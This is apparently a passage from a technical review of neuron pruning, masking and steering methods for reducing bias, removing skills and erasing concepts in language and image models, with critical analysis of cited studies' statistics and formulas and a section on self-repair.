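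They wrote 70 pairs of English prompts and 100 pairs of Spanish ones, with the two prompts in each pair differing in a single attribute. In one pair, the person applying for a job is Christian in one prompt and Muslim in the other, and both prompts stop just after "The interviewer thought". They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference in its activation between paired prompts, measured over all tokens. A neuron that weakens a stereotype can therefore score as high as one that strengthens it.

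The highest scores were mostly near the end of the network. In all 30 combinations of model, language and type of bias, the last layer had the highest average. This may be partly because the score doesn't adjust for a neuron's usual range and so favours layers with large activations.

Martra and colleagues then zeroed between 1 and 40 neurons at a time and ran the BBQ benchmark. Half of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is "unknown". The other half include the facts needed to answer, so bias appears as errors that favour the stereotype. The table covers English-language questions about religion. Positive scores indicate stereotyped answers, and negative scores indicate answers that go against the stereotype.

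| Model | Religion neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on ambiguous questions but increased it on clear ones, and zeroing 40 increased both. In the larger model, zeroing five made both slightly worse, while zeroing 20 removed most of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on clear ones.

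The models' text was just as inconsistent. Llama-3.2-1B originally wrote that a police officer threatened to shoot a Black man. With its five highest-scoring race neurons set to zero, it wrote that the officer demanded to search him. The same edit made the model continue a story about a Latino family by having their neighbours come to hate them, which the original model had not done. Martra and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the range of effects, so the examples don't show how common each effect is.

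Martra and colleagues blame the missing sign, because without it the selected sets mix neurons that strengthen a stereotype with neurons that weaken it, and the result depends on which kind dominates. This is plausible, but chance could explain many of the smaller changes. The score on BBQ's 600 ambiguous questions about religion is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of anti-stereotyped ones, divided by 600. A fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means that this difference dropped from 32 to 22, and five answers switching from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped would be enough to cause that. In the larger model the difference fell from 36 to 9, which is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the clear questions moved in the same direction. Zeroing 20 random neurons from the same layers would show how much the scores move anyway, but the paper includes no such control.

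The Spanish results have the same problem. Zeroing Salamandra's five highest-scoring age neurons moved its religion score on ambiguous questions from −9.72% to −14.81%, while zeroing 20 age neurons moved it to −7.87%. Martra and colleagues attribute such effects to overlap between the neurons for different types of bias. But all three figures are multiples of 1/216, which suggests the test had only 216 questions.

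They also zeroed the neuron with the highest religion score, number 166 in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Its score was 32% above the runner-up's, yet zeroing it barely changed the results, and five of nine sample texts stayed identical. They infer that the rest of the circuit compensates. But the neuron is in the last layer, so no later layer could respond to the change. A simpler explanation is that the neuron reacts strongly to religion but has little influence on the next word, since the score does not measure that influence.

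They propose a score that keeps the sign, calculated from pairs of prompts in which one is known to produce the biased response. This would help, but a signed difference still ignores the neuron's outgoing vector, which integrated gap gradients take into account.

Martra and colleagues' main claim about ability is that zeroing at most 40 neurons preserved 99.49% of the model's performance. That average comes from four runs on Llama-3.2-1B that zeroed 5 or 20 neurons. They did not test ability after zeroing 40, the setting that made religious bias worse. A small loss is still believable, because 20 neurons are only 0.015% of the model's total. When Gamboa and colleagues suppressed a much larger share, 0.11%, of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its knowledge score fell by about ten points.

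### Removing a skill

Developers may also want to remove an ability, such as writing malicious code. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) used ordinary programming as a harmless stand-in for this ability. Their method, selective pruning, sets a neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias to zero.

It needs two collections of text: a forget set that represents the unwanted skill and a retain set that represents everything else. The score of neuron $n$ is

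$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n)+\epsilon}$$

where $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the set, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that is active on all kinds of text scores about 1, however strong its activations are, so the ratio gives some protection to general neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 2% of the feed-forward neurons, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this until none were left.

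In OPT-6.7B, an older language model, the researchers could lower accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while lowering accuracy on general text by 5%. Lowering code accuracy by 80% lowered general text accuracy by about 20%. The model never lost its programming ability while keeping all its other abilities. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect of skills that have more in common.

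Results also depended on the model. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text at any stage of pruning.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia is the only one of these four models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether this is right, but if it is, developers could train models whose skills are easier to remove.

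They also tried mean replacement, which adds each pruned neuron's average contribution on the retain set to the bias, but it did not work well in early tests on attention neurons. Wu and colleagues found the same technique useful for compressing Qwen models, though. The distribution of activations may explain the difference. Many attention neurons in OPT have activations that peak sharply at zero, and some have two separate peaks. If a neuron is usually at zero and occasionally at 10, its average is a value it almost never takes. Mean replacement is therefore not always less disruptive than zeroing, and the better choice probably depends on the neurons.

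Another experiment pruned Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic comments. The first step removed 0.5% of feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons, which lowered the share of outputs above the toxicity threshold from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second step of the same size, that share stayed at zero because the model now produced garbled text. MMLU accuracy dropped to 0%, and perplexity rose above 100,000.

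Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step removed neurons with very large activations that affect the normalisation layers. Such neurons would resemble the two general neurons in Llama-7B, whose activations are also unusually large. The model collapsed only when they pruned feed-forward neurons. If the loss of a few critical neurons caused the collapse, then selecting neurons by their ratio of activations did not reliably spare the critical ones, and a good score at one setting is weak evidence of how close the model is to collapse.

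They expect pruning to remove a behaviour more thoroughly than training a model to hide it, but they did not retrain the pruned models to test whether the behaviour comes back.

### Removing several concepts from an image generator

General units cause more trouble when a developer removes several things at once. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) deleted objects, artistic styles and nudity from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection between two units, so they prune individual weights. The paper's title refers to masking, but the masks only mark which weights to prune.

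For each concept, they generate images from prompts that contain it, such as "a golf ball on the table", and from prompts that omit it, such as "a table". A connection scores highly if its signal is stronger with the concept than without it by more than the signal normally varies. An image takes shape over many steps, so they combine the strength of this response with the share of steps in which it is large. The highest-scoring connections form the mask for that concept.

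To remove ten concepts, Deng and colleagues count how many of the ten masks contain each connection. They keep connections that appear in more than a chosen share of the masks and prune the other masked connections, which removes fewer than 0.3% of the weights in total. They report that pruning every connection in any of the masks severely degrades image quality, because some connections appear in most of the masks and help to form images of any kind.

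The same idea could help with bias in language models. A neuron that ranks highly for gender, age and religion, and also for arithmetic and cooking, is probably a general neuron. Counting how many unrelated topics each neuron ranks highly for would reveal this, while adding more examples about gender would not. The count might also spare neurons that contribute to several kinds of bias, so the comparison should include topics unrelated to social groups.

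To test removal, Deng and colleagues used an image classifier to identify the object in each picture. With all ten objects removed, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 1.9%. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match the captions they were generated from, fell only from 31.4 to 29.6 on ordinary captions. For nudity, a detector found 32 exposed body parts in images from the pruned model, compared with 743 originally, while the CLIP score hardly changed. However, detections in one of the eight categories rose from seven to eight.

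### What a small average loss can hide

The largest hidden side effect in these studies appeared when Deng and colleagues removed only five of the ten objects and checked the other five. The classifier recognised the remaining objects in 76.7% of images, down from 94.3% for the unmodified model. Deng and colleagues present this as good preservation, and ConceptPrune, an earlier pruning method, managed only 52.4%. Accuracy for petrol pumps, one of the objects the model was meant to keep, fell from 94.7% to 67.9%. General captions rarely mention petrol pumps or French horns, so the loss would barely affect a score averaged over thousands of such captions.

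Percentages of retained ability can also make a loss look smaller than it is. Martra and colleagues divide the pruned model's score by the original score without first subtracting the score expected from guessing. This matters a lot for a small model on four-choice tests, as the following calculation for Llama-3.2-1B shows.

| Test | Unpruned accuracy | "Retained" by a model that only guesses |
|---|---|---|
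| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.0% | 78% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 37.2% | 67% |
| HellaSwag, Spanish (everyday situations) | 47.3% | 53% |
| HellaSwag, English | 64.2% | 39% |

On this scale, a model that had lost all its general knowledge would still retain 78% of its MMLU score by guessing. Zeroing five religion neurons produced the worst single result for this model, which retained 97.93% of its ARC-Challenge score. The score fell by 0.77 percentage points, which is about 6% of the model's margin over guessing, or three times the 2.07% loss measured against the full score.

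Averaging also mixes noise with consistent losses. ARC-Challenge scores fell in all four runs that make up the 99.49%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in all four. MMLU scores rose in three runs and fell in one, which Martra and colleagues attribute to chance. Each of these losses is small, but combining them with random gains makes the average look closer to perfect than the results on the tests that consistently got worse.

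The most useful test missing from the bias studies would measure abilities close to the removed behaviour. Yu and Ananiadou checked science, reading, arithmetic and everyday physical reasoning, but not whether the edited models still use "mother" and "herself" where the text calls for them. BBQ offers an easy check of this kind, because accuracy on its clear questions shows whether a model can still use stated facts about a person's religion or gender. Martra and colleagues included this measure but report only bias scores for the pruned models, so a model that had lost this ability could appear less biased.

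## A direct comparison of permanent pruning and adjustable masking

The experiments described so far changed the network in the same way on every input, so they could not show whether it helps to suppress neurons only when necessary. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested this in *Context-aware Fairness Evaluation and Mitigation in LLMs*, later published in the Findings of the ACL in July 2026 as *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*. They compared static pruning with a mask whose strength changes during a conversation, and they report that the mask reduces bias more and harms the model's answers less.

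### The case against permanent removal

The argument for adjustable masking is based on the assumption that the neurons behind a bias are often polysemantic. A neuron that amplifies a stereotype in one conversation may help produce ordinary facts in another. Bias also tends to build up over a conversation, for example when a later question refers back to a group the user has already described in loaded terms. Pruning disables the neuron in every turn, including turns with no bias, so the answers become less specific and less relevant. A mask that acts only when bias appears should avoid most of this loss.

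This argument is against constant suppression, whether or not the change is stored permanently, so it applies equally to static masks. According to the appendix, the paper's pruning baseline is itself a static mask, which suppresses the neurons with the highest attribution scores at every step of every turn. The main text instead cites Yang and colleagues' CRISPR method for this baseline, so the neurons may have been selected differently. Anyone running the software could switch off either the static mask or the adjustable one, so reversibility cannot explain any difference between them.

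### From a bias score to a mask

The method has four stages. In the first, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude each rate the model's reply in turn $t$ from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strongly biased). The weighted average of the two ratings is the bias score $S_t$.

The second stage uses integrated gradients to trace this score back to feed-forward neurons. For each neuron, Nadeem and colleagues take the highest attribution on any token, then average over examples and over paraphrases of the instruction. They also distinguish the current turn's influence from influence carried over from earlier turns. They mainly target neurons with high carry-over scores in the last 40% of the layers.

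It is unclear how this stage works in practice. Integrated gradients require the derivative of a score with respect to each activation, but a judge like GPT-3.5-Turbo returns only a number. The gradients presumably came from something else, such as the model's own probability of giving a particular answer. The ranking also uses absolute values, so it can select neurons that weaken a stereotype. Martra and colleagues identified the same problem in their own method.

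In the third stage, a "memory consistency probe" produces a second score, $C_t$. According to the main text, the probe uses pairs of affirmative and negative questions to estimate how strongly neurons preserve a biased concept from turn to turn. The appendix describes it as a comparison of the selected neurons' activations in earlier and later turns. These definitions can give different results. For example, if a model stays neutral throughout a conversation, its activations may be very consistent even though there is no bias to preserve.

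The last stage combines both scores in a gate. With the weights that the authors chose for the two scores, it is

$$g = \sigma(S_t + 0.8\,C_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and rises with its input. According to the appendix, a gate of 1 leaves a neuron unchanged, and biased neurons should get a gate close to 0. The printed formula does the opposite, as a few values show. The last column gives the result subtracted from 1, which is presumably what was intended.

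| Bias score $S_t$ | Memory score $C_t$ | Gate as printed | Gate if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

As printed, the gate halves a neuron's contribution when there is no bias and keeps 86% of it when bias is highest. This is probably a misprint, but reversing the gate would only partly fix it. The reversed gate would still halve the selected neurons' contributions in a conversation with no bias, although Nadeem and colleagues say the model regains its full capacity in that case. The appendix mentions thresholds below which the mask stays off, which would solve this, but gives no values for them.

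The appendix also prints the gate in a different place from the one the text describes:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l \odot \mathrm{FFN}_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, $\mathrm{FFN}_l$ is the feed-forward block, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This formula scales coordinates of the block's output, and each coordinate combines contributions from every neuron in the block. According to the text, however, the mask scales individual neurons. Only the code that produced the results could show which operation was used.

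The source of the bias score when the model is in use is also unclear. The judge can only rate a finished reply, so its score arrives too late to change that reply. The system would have to write each reply twice or use the score from the previous turn, and the second option would let the first biased reply reach the user. The appendix calls the score a control signal for the mask, but also says that the judge runs only offline and that the deployed model applies stored masks and activation thresholds. It doesn't define what replaces $S_t$. If the neurons' activations replace it, the method's success depends on how well those activations reveal bias.

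### Bias scores on two models

Nadeem and colleagues ran three tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. The first measures whether the model agrees with 62 political statements, in English and five languages of Pakistan. The second, BBQ, has questions about six social attributes. The third, FairMT-Bench, has 10,000 multi-turn conversations across six tasks. The table shows the average of the six bias percentages for each test.

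| Model | Test | No intervention | Static pruning | Dynamic mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Political statements | 58.3 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| Mistral | BBQ | 39.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 |
| Mistral | FairMT-Bench | 43.8 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek | Political statements | 48.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek | BBQ | 35.2 | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek | FairMT-Bench | 36.5 | 29.5 | 20.5 |

The dynamic mask left less bias than pruning in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Pruning did better on gender in BBQ for Mistral (21.5% against 26.4%), on Mistral's "jailbreak tips" conversations (22.0% against 29.4%) and on DeepSeek's "fixed format" conversations (23.5% against 29.1%). On the last two, the dynamic mask also left more bias than no intervention, which gave 22.5% and 26.1%. The paper's statement that the mask lowers bias across all task types is wrong. Jailbreaks are attempts to get around a model's safety training,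 so the mask may have weakened refusal, as happened in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The results don't test this explanation. Pruning also increased bias in some cases, such as DeepSeek's bias on religion in BBQ, which rose from 33.7% to 44.5%.

According to the text accompanying a later experiment, static pruning produces the largest immediate reduction in bias. The main results mostly show the reverse, even on the political statements and BBQ, which involve only one reply. Perhaps the later experiment pruned more neurons.

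The main results are also hard to reconcile with the gate. If both methods targeted the same neurons, pruning removed their entire contribution, while the gate as printed, in either direction, removes only part of it. Partial suppression could then reduce bias more than pruning only if removing the rest of the contribution made the model more biased. This is possible because the ranking can include neurons that weaken stereotypes. Alternatively, the two methods may have changed different neurons. In either case, the dynamic mask's advantage may not come from its response to context.

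The stated margins of error look too small. For Mistral in English, the bias score on political statements is 46.7%, plus or minus 2.1 points. The appendix says each prompt gets one reply and the score reflects the proportion of biased replies. If each of the 62 statements received one yes-or-no verdict, the 95% margin would be about 12 points, and Mistral's Urdu score of 49.4% would be impossible, because 30 of 62 is 48.4% and 31 of 62 is 50%. The scores must therefore average graded ratings or repeated answers. Repeating the same 62 statements would reduce the margin but would not show that the result holds for other statements. Small differences, such as DeepSeek's English scores of 12.5% with pruning and 11.2% with the dynamic mask, mean little. The gap between Mistral's Pashto scores, 54.3% and 31.0%, is harder to attribute to chance.

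GPT-3.5-Turbo was the main judge of the multi-turn results and the main source of the score used to choose neurons. If its ratings also controlled the dynamic mask during the tests, the mask could adjust to those ratings in each turn, an advantage that pruning lacked. Two human annotators checked 20% of the samples and agreed well with each other, but this doesn't show that they agreed with the judge. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the benchmark's own bias scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the replies identically.

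### What the mask preserves

The main evidence on capability comes from an ablation study in which Nadeem and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Version | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dynamic mask | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Without attribution | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
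| Without the memory probe | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Static pruning | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The paper defines knowledge retention as the share of texts in which the model loses no knowledge, so 0.61 is not comparable with accuracy on an exam-style test. Pruned models gave shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers, even to neutral questions.

These scores do not show how much either method reduces capability, because the study leaves out the unmodified model. The study also reports no bias scores alongside them, so pruning may have done more damage only because it suppressed more bias. A fair comparison would measure capability at equal reductions in bias, as it would for Gamboa and colleagues' three models.

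The loss is surprisingly large if pruning removed only a few neurons. In a separate test, Nadeem and colleagues found that silencing the top 25 neurons had the greatest effect on bias, while silencing random ones had little. Martra and colleagues zeroed up to 20 neurons in a much smaller model, and its benchmark scores hardly changed. Judging free conversation may reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss, or the ablation study may have pruned many more than 25 neurons.

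The version without the memory probe applies a fixed mask in every turn. If that mask had set the same neurons to zero as pruning did, the two versions would have given identical answers. But the fixed mask scored 0.77 on knowledge and pruning scored 0.61, so they must have differed in strength or in the neurons they affected. If the fixed mask only weakened the neurons, gentler suppression would account for half of the dynamic mask's advantage over pruning on knowledge and about a third on coherence. This part of the benefit would not depend on responding to context, so a developer could get it permanently by shrinking the neurons' outgoing weights.

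*SGM* (2025), a method for reducing toxicity in models that process both images and text, uses this kind of graded but fixed suppression. It gives each neuron a score $a$, the probability that a random toxic example activates the neuron more strongly than a random harmless one. Neurons that score above a threshold have their activations multiplied by

$$\lambda = 2(1-a)$$

so a neuron that scores 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activation and one that separates the examples perfectly is silenced. The multiplier is the same for every input. To find out what context adds, a study would need to compare a dynamic mask with a fixed one of the same average strength.

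Nadeem and colleagues also report that their mask made answers more accurate, faithful and relevant than the unmodified model's. Some of this improvement may come from a judge that scores cautious answers higher. One of their examples is less convincing because the masked model's answer describes "an eye for an eye" as a restorative approach in modern contexts, although the phrase is a standard expression for retribution.

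### Bias that returns during a conversation

FairMT-Bench can detect bias that a single question would miss, because a model may refuse a biased question on its own but accept the same idea after several turns of suggestive remarks. Nadeem and colleagues found that, without a mask, bias scores rose as conversations went on. The scores also rose with the dynamic mask, but more slowly.

The evidence that bias returns under a fixed mask is weaker. According to the paper, the fixed mask reduced bias in the early turns, but the model later refused more requests, gave less relevant answers and drifted off topic. The paper treats these changes as a sign that bias had returned, but they are signs of poorer answers, and a refusal usually contains no stereotype. Bias scores for each turn under the fixed mask would show whether it had, but the paper describes this result only in words.

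If a fixed mask sets a neuron to zero, the neuron stays at zero throughout the conversation. Bias can still return because the attention blocks still process the earlier conversation, and neurons outside the mask may respond to it. Suppressing the masked neurons more strongly can't help, since they are already at zero. The memory probe could improve on the fixed mask only if that mask only partly suppressed its neurons, or if the system chose new neurons as the conversation continued. The second explanation is less likely because, according to the appendix, the masks are computed before deployment.

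Dynamic masks may even have a disadvantage here. Language models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them when generating later ones. If the mask was off in the second turn, the stored results from that turn include the effects of the unmasked neurons, which can influence later turns even after the mask switches on. Recomputing the earlier turns with the mask on would remove these effects but require extra computation. This isn't necessary with a mask that is always on, because the masked neurons never affect the stored results.

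### Conditional and constant suppression in other studies

Two studies isolate the effect of context better, although neither masks neurons. Each compares applying the same kind of intervention constantly with applying it only when a detector fires, and both versions are reversible.

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) changed the residual stream of six chat models. They gave the model 110 questions from BBQ, each once with a stereotyped answer and once with a neutral one such as "Not enough information". The average difference in activation was a vector that pushes the model towards neutral answers. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model was about to give a biased answer, and added the vector only when the classifier predicted one.

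The table shows results on BBQ for four of the models. (The two Vicuna models have identical figures for the constant vector in this test, so at least one set is probably a copying error.) The bias score covers the ambiguous questions, and zero is best.

| Model | Accuracy: none | Accuracy: constant | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: none | Bias: constant | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
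| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% | 2.44 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% | 5.86 | 0.05 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% | 13.62 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% | 10.30 | 2.29 | 3.75 |

The constant vector brought bias closer to zero in all four models, but the conditional one gave accuracy 7 to 28 points higher. One would expect this if the vector pushes models to answer "not enough information", which is wrong for BBQ's clear questions. A good detector should avoid applying the vector to those questions.

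However, Li and colleagues built the detector's dataset from 58,492 BBQ examples, the number of questions in the whole benchmark, and used four fifths of the data for training. The training data therefore included most of the test questions. A detector in a real product would have to handle unfamiliar wording and would probably make more mistakes.

The same dataset included 10,266 MMLU questions, so it is not surprising that conditional steering barely changed Llama-3-8B's MMLU score, from 68.37% to 68.34%. Its accuracy on two science tests that weren't in the dataset did not change, which is better evidence that the detector isn't triggered by harmless questions. But the researchers didn't run the constant vector on these tests, so the results don't show how much capability the detector preserved.

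As printed, the formula for the vector in their paper subtracts the neutral activations from the biased ones, so adding the vector would make the model more biased. Since bias fell, the experiment must have used the opposite sign. The printed gate in Nadeem and colleagues' paper may contain a similar error, so it should not be given too much weight.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, tried to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in Gemma-2-2B by changing the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first chose features that are much more active on dangerous texts than on ordinary ones. For each input, they calculate

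$$\rho = \frac{\text{tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}}{\text{all tokens in the input}}$$

and intervene only if $\rho$ is above a threshold. In that case they set all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. The static alternative, from earlier work by Farrell and colleagues, changes a feature wherever it is active, whatever the rest of the text is about.

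The conditional method reduced accuracy to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, on questions about dangerous biology that the original model always answered correctly. Farrell and colleagues' method reduced it to 59.2%. Both kept about 99% accuracy on general questions chosen in the same way. Because the two methods select features differently, Muhamed and colleagues also compared static and conditional suppression using their own selection method for both. Strong static suppression removed the dangerous knowledge but also lowered general accuracy. Conditional suppression reduced dangerous knowledge by a similar or larger amount while keeping general accuracy above 99%.

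They also prove that conditional suppression has fewer side effects than constant suppression of the same features if the detector lets some harmless inputs through unchanged and catches every dangerous input that constant suppression would have changed. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but the second condition is hard to meet. In their experiments, raising the threshold above the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on ordinary text protected general knowledge but let more dangerous content through, while lowering it below the 90th caused more side effects. Even at the 95th percentile, about 5% of the ordinary texts used to set the threshold would trigger the intervention. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar trade-off for individual activations by slightly raising the value a feature must reach before the method suppresses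 it.

Together, these studies make it plausible that conditional suppression preserves more capability than constant suppression when the detector is accurate. An additional control that triggers the same intervention at random, on the same share of inputs, would strengthen the case, because some of the benefit could come from intervening less often.

Conditional suppression depends on reversibility, because the original weights must remain available for inputs that the detector doesn't flag, but reversibility alone does not preserve capability.

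### Running costs

Nadeem and colleagues state that their mask adds about 1.3 milliseconds per turn to an ordinary pass of 28.1 milliseconds, or nearly 5%. Their own timings suggest that it adds only about 0.26 milliseconds per turn, or roughly 1%. On a test set of 113 conversations with 565 turns, calculating the gates took 0.09 seconds and applying them took 0.056 seconds, which is about 1.3 milliseconds per conversation.

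The low figure applies only if the slow stages run in advance. On the same conversations, attribution took 79.4 seconds and the memory probe about 75, compared with 15.9 seconds for the ordinary passes. Running both stages during the conversation would bring the total to nearly 11 times the ordinary time, not counting any calls to the judge. The paper says in one place that the masks are computed before deployment and in another that attribution runs once per turn. It also warns that the extra computation may not scale well to very large deployments.

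Changing activations takes very little arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that adding a vector to the residual stream of Llama-2-7B increases the computation per token by about 0.00003%. Adding the vector takes 4,096 additions, while masking 500 neurons takes 500 multiplications. A static mask merged into the weights adds no computation.

Most of the extra computation in dynamic masking comes from deciding when and how strongly to intervene. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that fixed steering vectors caused almost no delay, but its own method took longer to generate each token because it calculates a new adjustment every time. A detector that runs once per prompt should need less computation, but it can't react to bias that appears halfway through a reply.

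Software may be a bigger obstacle to masking than arithmetic. Many developers run open models with vLLM, a program that processes requests from many users at high speed. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which introduces a plug-in to address this, the standard package does not let developers read or change a model's internal activations. Conditional methods are especially hard to support because they may read an activation in one layer and use it to change a later layer in the same pass. *OrigaMI* (2026) explains that the serving software must carry out these steps in the right order and place, and that the overhead depends on how well it combines them with its normal work. A pruned model needs no such support because the software can run it as an ordinary set of weights.

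## Compensation by the rest of the network without retraining

Silencing a neuron changes the residual stream that every later layer takes as input, so those layers' outputs change too. Self-repair occurs when these output changes make up for part of the neuron's lost contribution within the same forward pass. Pruning a neuron and masking it to zero produce the same residual stream, so both trigger the same compensation.

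A benchmark run on the silenced model already accounts for self-repair. When Gamboa and colleagues zeroed 500 neurons in Llama, 15% of the bias score remained, and that figure includes the response of the later layers. Self-repair is mainly a problem for developers who predict the result from the neurons alone, for example from how strongly the neurons' outgoing vectors favour "woman" over "man".

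### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the leading token's score, excluding any influence through later layers. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and computed the direct effects again.

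In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. The name comes from the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off. These invented numbers show how the two responses combine:

| Direct effect on the leading token | Original | A ablated, later layers frozen | A ablated, later layers respond |
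|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Late feed-forward layer C | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Layer A contributed 2.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.6, because layer B adds 0.6 more and layer C subtracts 0.8 less. The later layers restore 70% of the loss, about the share that McGrath and colleagues found for middle layers. Other researchers had suspected that dropout causes this compensation, since it trains a network to cope with missing units. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

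McGrath and colleagues also distinguished two ways in which an ablation can leave the output unchanged. A later component may always have cancelled the ablated component's effect, so that the ablated component never affected the output. Or a later component may stay inactive until the earlier one is ablated, and then replace it. Later work has mostly focused on telling these two cases apart.

### Single attention heads

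Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

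Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

One cause turned out to be layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

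$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's score was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough figure.

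Normalisation should matter much less for bias scores that compare two words. If the head contributed 0.5 of the 1.0 gap in scores between "woman" and "man", removing it leaves 0.5, and the same rescaling raises that only to 0.51. Rescaling all scores together cannot change which word ranks higher.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few feed-forward neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. A developer therefore can't expect to stop the compensation by adding a short, fixed list of neurons to a mask. Silencing an erasing neuron could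 even backfire by strengthening the token it normally suppresses.

### The dose account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) challenged this account in October in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that apparent repair often comes from a later component that was already counteracting the silenced one and now has less to counteract. The amount of apparent repair then depends on how far the ablation moved the activation.

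To measure that distance they use pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting the activation to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. The table applies this formula to neuron 3114 from Yu and Ananiadou's work and to an invented example in which a neuron's activation is 0.60 on the original prompt and 0.50 on the partner.

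| Activation set to | "The nurse is a" (1.09) | "The guard is a" (−0.03) | Invented prompt (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −0.95 | +0.95 | −11 |
| 0.53, the nurse–guard average | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

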